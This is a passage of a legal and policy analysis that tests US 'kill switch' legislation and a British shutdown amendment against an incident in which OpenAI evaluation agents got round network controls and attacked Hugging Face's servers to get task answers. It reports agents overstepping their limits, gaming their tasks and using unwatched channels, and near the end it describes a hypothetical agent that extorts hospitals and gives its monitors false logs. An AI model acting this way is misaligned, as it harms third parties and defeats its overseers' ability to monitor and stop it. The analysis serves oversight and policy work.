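- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of "economic damages"
- "concealment of a capability, intention, or action" by the system "from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism"
- "a loss-of-control scenario"

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator", again outside testing. After the word "including", it lists four cases:

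- the system disobeys instructions "in a context relating to critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context"
- it alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without authorisation
- it subverts "a monitoring or shutdown mechanism"
- it gains access to its own model weights without authorisation

Neither company reports that the models resisted an instruction to shut down, and nobody died. Whether the attack caused $100 million of damage depends on whose losses count. Hugging Face had to rebuild some machines and replace credentials, which probably cost far less. But OpenAI also delayed the training of its newest models, and the total could be much higher if a developer's own delay counts as "economic damages". The bill does not specify whether it does, so even its numerical condition has borderline cases.

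It is also doubtful that the models' behaviour counts as concealment. The models communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, but using a channel nobody is watching is not clearly the same as hiding from a monitor.

The Secretary would therefore have to rely mainly on loss of control. OpenAI could defeat this argument by showing that the attack was part of a test, that the bill does not cover a model it had not released, or that the models were pursuing a goal it had given them.

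### Conduct that starts inside a test

The company and the government would read the exception for testing differently:

- Conduct is inside testing as long as a test is causing it, wherever it takes place.
- Conduct is outside testing once it leaves the environment that the testers control.

The government's best argument starts from the bill's definition of red-teaming, which is structured testing "in a controlled environment" that simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, and those servers were real. The exception presumably exists so that companies can provoke dangerous behaviour safely, like the laboratory that lets a system ignore commands inside a sealed computer. That reason does not apply once the system breaks into somebody else's computers.

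OpenAI's best argument relies on the words "or other structured testing". Since red-teaming is structured testing with three features, *other* structured testing must lack at least one of them, and the missing feature could be the controlled environment. Testing a self-driving car on a public road, for example, is structured testing without a controlled environment. The July evaluation had set tasks and automatic marking, and it was still running when the models entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wrote that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

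The government's reading seems better, because "structured" suggests a planned test, and nobody planned a test of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the agents noted in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope". But a court that sympathised with OpenAI could adopt the company's argument without stretching the bill's wording.

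According to the same account, agents had already found unauthorised ways to reach the internet during training runs in May and June. An exception for testing does not obviously cover training, so this earlier behaviour might be a covered incident more clearly than the attack itself, a problem the drafters probably did not expect. Yet models often misbehave in training, and developers use training partly to correct them.

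A drafter could settle much of this by extending the exception to training and ending it as soon as a system enters a computer whose owner has not agreed to the experiment.

### A model that nobody could buy

Most of the attack came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released, played a smaller part.

The bill applies to "covered technology" in the hands of a "covered entity". An AI system is covered technology if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, whether or not the company has released it. OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may well qualify. The definition of a covered entity is harder to apply. It is a company that does all of the following:

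- operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one
- makes "such technology" available to a third party
- earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates

If "such technology" means the specific model an order concerns, OpenAI was not a covered entity for the prototype, which had no customers or revenue. If it means covered technology in general, the bill covers OpenAI because of its other models, and the Secretary can issue an order about any sufficiently expensive model the company operates.

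Under the narrow reading, the bill would cover no model in the year of its release, because a model released in 2026 earned nothing in 2025. It would not have covered Claude Fable 5 in June, three days after its launch, although the sponsors present the bill as an answer to that episode. Courts presume that a legislature did not intend an absurd result, as in the case of the surgeon of Bologna, and this result is close to absurd.

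OpenAI could still quote the bill's sponsors against the broad reading. The sponsors' announcement refers to future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". In an interview reported in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said the power was for use "after you complete your model". The bill also exempts companies that operate a covered technology for "non-commercial utilization only". But a company that sells AI models usually does its research for commercial reasons, so this exemption may not cover a prototype, even one that nobody could buy.

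The broad reading is probably right, since a law about the most powerful models would achieve little if it left out the newest ones. Adding the words "whether or not it has released the technology" would be safer.

### Which goal OpenAI intended

OpenAI gave the models hacking problems to solve, and they attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions. The company's best argument is that it intended this goal and objected only to the means. In July it described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" in pursuit of "a rather narrow testing goal". Lieu (2026) inadvertently supports this argument in *AI is already too powerful*, writing that the model "was just trying to finish its homework".

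The government can describe the goal more narrowly. OpenAI wanted the models to find flaws in the software it had given them, and taking the answers from another company is a different goal. A pupil who steals exam answers shares the teacher's goal if that goal is a good mark, but not if it is learning to solve the problems. The bill does not specify how narrowly to describe a goal, and that choice can decide the case.

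OpenAI's account of 26 August supports the government. It describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and information that might help the others. Many had already found the correct answer but kept attacking for days because they wrongly believed they needed more to get full marks. A Secretary deciding on 21 July would have had only the earlier account, in which the models' goal looks much more like the one OpenAI had set.

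The bill's list of cases also supports the government. It includes altering a safety restriction and subverting a monitor, which are usually means to some further goal. Listing them would be strange if unauthorised means could never show that a system had an unintended goal. The models got round controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet, which is at least close to altering a safety restriction.

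But this reading makes the condition very broad. OpenAI acknowledges that current models often cheat on their tasks, for instance by finding answers on public websites. An AI system that does this for a customer arguably also pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The bill sets no minimum harm for a loss-of-control scenario, so a large company might have thousands of covered incidents a day.

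That would be bad for the bill because the company would have to report each of them and the Secretary would nearly always have a recent incident to cite. A condition that is met every day does not restrain the official, who can act on any day. The relocation claim would then be close to true of this trigger, and the duty to act proportionately would be the main limit left.

Whether the words "another high-stakes context" narrow the condition depends on how a court reads "including". If the word introduces only examples, the phrase adds almost nothing, because the general definition already covers unintended goals where little is at stake. If it introduces a complete list, a system that merely disobeyed instructions would meet the definition only when the stakes were high.

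Hugging Face would be a difficult case even then. Many developers download models from it, so tampering could have spread to their products. But the bill's reference to high-stakes contexts follows "critical infrastructure", so a court might limit it to comparable things such as hospitals and weapons. Hugging Face also found no tampering in its public models and software packages. The argument for high stakes seems stronger, because "context" refers to what could go wrong rather than to what did. The Secretary could publish examples of high-stakes contexts before any incident, much as an agency turns Hart's "safe system" of work into rules for each industry, but the bill does not require it.

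### An incident that has already happened

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June probably would not have met this condition, because the researchers had set out to test those safeguards and the model did what they asked. The government could argue that the model disobeyed Anthropic's instructions in a high-stakes context, but it would then have to overcome the exception for testing.

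If so, the bill would not have authorised the June shutdown. Commerce could still have used the export rules, which the bill leaves unchanged. The bill also would not have allowed the Secretary to act solely because OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

The bill's supporters often describe a wider power. Lieu writes that it would apply to a model "that poses a catastrophic risk", and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed the bill, refers to a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only to describe the gradual measures that the Secretary should consider requiring companies to be able to take. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, which also supports the bill, argues that governments should be able to act on evidence of "an imminent AI-related emergency",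 which a power limited to past incidents would not allow.

The narrower wording has some merit. An incident that has already happened is easier to verify than a forecast, and most of the incidents on the list can occur without harm. If a system hides an action from its monitors, the Secretary can act before anyone dies, whereas California's SB 53 mostly requires a report only after someone has been hurt. But if a company's tests showed that a model was about to become uncontrollable, the Secretary would have to wait until it did. A better compromise might allow a pause of a few days on evidence of a credible risk and require an actual incident for anything longer.

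The Secretary also has to learn of the incident. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after it "becomes aware" of it. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, security staff opened an investigation on 5 July, and the company connected its models to Hugging Face on 20 July. The report would have been due by mid-June if the 15 days ran from late May, on 20 July if they ran from 5 July, and on 4 August if they ran from 20 July.

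OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July investigation did not know how significant the earlier activity was. A company can therefore have all the relevant facts even if no one there has put them together. The bill does not specify whether such a company is "aware".

### What the Secretary decides

Under the bill, an order depends on the Secretary's determination rather than on the incident itself. The Secretary must act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need the agreement of either of those two. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the Homeland Security Secretary as the official who would decide when to use the switch.

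A company that thinks the Secretary is wrong has two ways to object:

1. Within 48 hours, it can ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force, and the Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal.
2. Within 60 days of the order, it can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

The company could spend a week asking the Secretary, who made the finding, to withdraw it. If it kept its system running that week, it could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or $140 million in total. But the text does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court, so a careful company would probably ask the Secretary and go to court at the same time.

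The bill does not set a deadline for the court or say how closely judges should review the determination. American courts usually decide for themselves what a statute means and defer more to an agency's findings of fact. That would help OpenAI, because its strongest arguments concern the meaning of "structured testing", "such technology" and "intended". It would help much less in a dispute over whether a system had concealed something.

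An order also has no expiry date. The Secretary has to send Congress a report that covers the determination, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require Congress to vote. Confidential information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders may not be able to check the finding. Both gaps would be easy to fix, since the WHO already sets expiry dates for its recommendations and publishes its reasons.

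The Secretary can also change part of the trigger. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, the Secretary must update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology". The factors the Secretary must consider include the burden on small businesses and the abilities of the technology, and the Secretary may consider any other factor "the Secretary determines relevant".

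The Secretary could use the first update to state that unreleased models count, which would remove one of OpenAI's arguments before the next incident. But a Secretary could also use an update to bring in a company the administration disliked or leave out one it favoured. This is more tempting just after an incident than before anyone knows which company will have the next one.

The bill does not allow the Secretary to redefine a covered incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also make rules about which incidents the bill covers, but the annual updates apply only to the companies and the technology. The Secretary would have to persuade Congress to change the danger being tested for, whereas a developer that writes its own capability thresholds can make that change itself.

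### Britain's "last-resort" amendment

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a different condition in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026). Eleven others backed the amendment, including Conservatives, a member of Plaid Cymru and an independent. The House of Commons had not yet considered it in early June.

NC12 would let a minister make regulations that give ministers the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems that data centres use or deploy, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Such an emergency exists if the minister has "reasonable grounds to believe" that:

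- there is a security or operational compromise of a relevant computer system
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre has caused it or contributed to it
- it poses a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

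This condition avoids two of the hardest questions raised by the American bill. It has no exception for testing, so an attack that began in a test would still count. The AI system's goals do not matter, because the definition covers compromises by "autonomous or non-autonomous means", which would include a human hacker using AI.

It is clearer about unreleased models and excludes most of them. An AI system is "used or deployed" only if it is available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services, and OpenAI's prototype was available to neither. A minister could still have relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack, because a system only has to contribute.

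But the July incident would almost certainly not have met the catastrophic risk condition. The attackers reached limited data at one company, and Hugging Face had contained the attack by the time OpenAI announced its part. The British condition sets a high threshold for harm, while the American bill sets no such threshold for loss of control. Someone who wants the July incident to justify an emergency order will therefore prefer the American wording, though anyone worried about officials using the power over trivial matters should prefer the British one.

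"Reasonable grounds to believe" resembles the "reasonable cause to believe" in *Liversidge*. British judges have since accepted Lord Atkin's reading of those words, so a court would now probably ask whether the minister's grounds were in fact reasonable.

NC12 also requires the minister to report to Parliament within seven days, giving reasons, and to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. These duties are more definite than the American duty to report to Congress, but Parliament could not revoke the direction by a vote, a power the Reichstag had over decrees under Article 48.

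The amendment expressly provides for an application to the High Court only when officials enforce compliance, for example by closing premises or turning systems off themselves. The court could then cancel or change the requirements and order compensation, which the American bill does not offer. An operator that obeys the minister's direction at once does not get the same remedy. It could presumably still ask for ordinary judicial review, but it seems odd to give the clearest remedy to the operator that did not comply. The drafters could extend the remedy to the minister's first direction.

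### Objections to shutdown powers and the sponsors' replies

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when officials would be justified in using it. Hall reports in the Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that experts are asking similar questions.

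The American bill is reasonably clear about who decides. The July incident suggests that Klaassen and Frazier are right that it is less clear about when a shutdown can be ordered, since reasonable lawyers could disagree over whether the condition held. They also have a point about what an order would shut down. A research prototype did most of the damage in July, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. An order against Sol could have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the test, and their only protection would have been the word "proportionate".

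Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the Cato Institute, that fear of AI could make the use of emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. The requirement that an incident "has occurred" partly addresses this concern. But an incident need not be an emergency, and it could be very minor under the bill's definition of loss of control.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the strongest form of another objection, that a shutdown could itself do the damage. The danger is real if hospitals or power companies come to depend on a model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and the possibility of switching to a backup system, when writing rules about what companies must be able to do. It does not repeat this requirement in the clause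 on emergency orders, where it matters most. A court could read the requirement into "proportionate", but Congress could also add it to the clause explicitly.

Lieu's main reply is that the alternative is worse. The government can already shut models down, as it did in June, when it "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that had no defined thresholds or intermediate steps. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. This is a strong argument for having some procedure, but it is weakened by the fact that Commerce would keep its export powers under the bill, so the government could improvise again.

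Lieu also argues that the bill puts lesser restrictions first and allows a shutdown "only when nothing less will do". The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, and it directs the Secretary to consider a graduated framework when deciding what capabilities companies must have. But it does not forbid a shutdown when a lesser measure would work. Lieu should have little objection to adding that prohibition, since it is what he says he wants.

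The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. That requirement is the least controversial part of the bill, and people who support it can still disagree about which official should be able to order a shutdown.

### Carrying out the order

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to stop it. If US officials concluded tomorrow that a system had escaped control, they could not quickly and lawfully cut its electricity.

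The paper arranges the possible responses in order:

1. The developer or the company using the system detects the problem.
2. They disconnect it from the network or cancel its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building's computers.
5. The government forces network companies to cut the connection.
6. A utility or grid operator cuts the electricity.

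Each step can fail. Shutting down a model does not stop copies on computers that the developer doesn't control. Those computers may be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more sites can run one. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a medium-sized company licenses a powerful model, adapts it for hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent.

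The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help here. The agent's conduct could easily be a covered incident, but the medium-sized company is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the technology, so it would not be a covered entity. The original developer might be one, but an order would achieve little because the developer could not switch the agent off. Lieu acknowledges a similar gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. He said in August that the bill as written would not affect them, and called them "a difficult problem".

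The criticism is less fair to the part of the bill that deals with the largest companies. They would have to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and CISA would verify by audit or inspection that they had complied with an order. These provisions do address implementation, but only the third of the paper's six steps. NC12 goes further in one respect, since it would require data centre operators to install the necessary equipment, keep secure lines to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises.

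The models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and the company began to stop the evaluation on the day its monitoring raised the alarm, so shutting them down was not the main difficulty in July. But that was more than a week after the agents had first used Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face had already dealt with the intrusion on its own. An emergency order on 21 July would mostly have required OpenAI to do what it was already doing.

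Detection is harder still if the system interferes with it. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might have to fall back on cutting the power, one of which is that people can't agree quickly enough that a system has escaped control. They add that a capable system could prevent agreement by deceiving or persuading the people responsible. In their example, the agent gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. A Secretary who had only those logs would find that no incident had occurred, even when acting honestly and reading the bill correctly.
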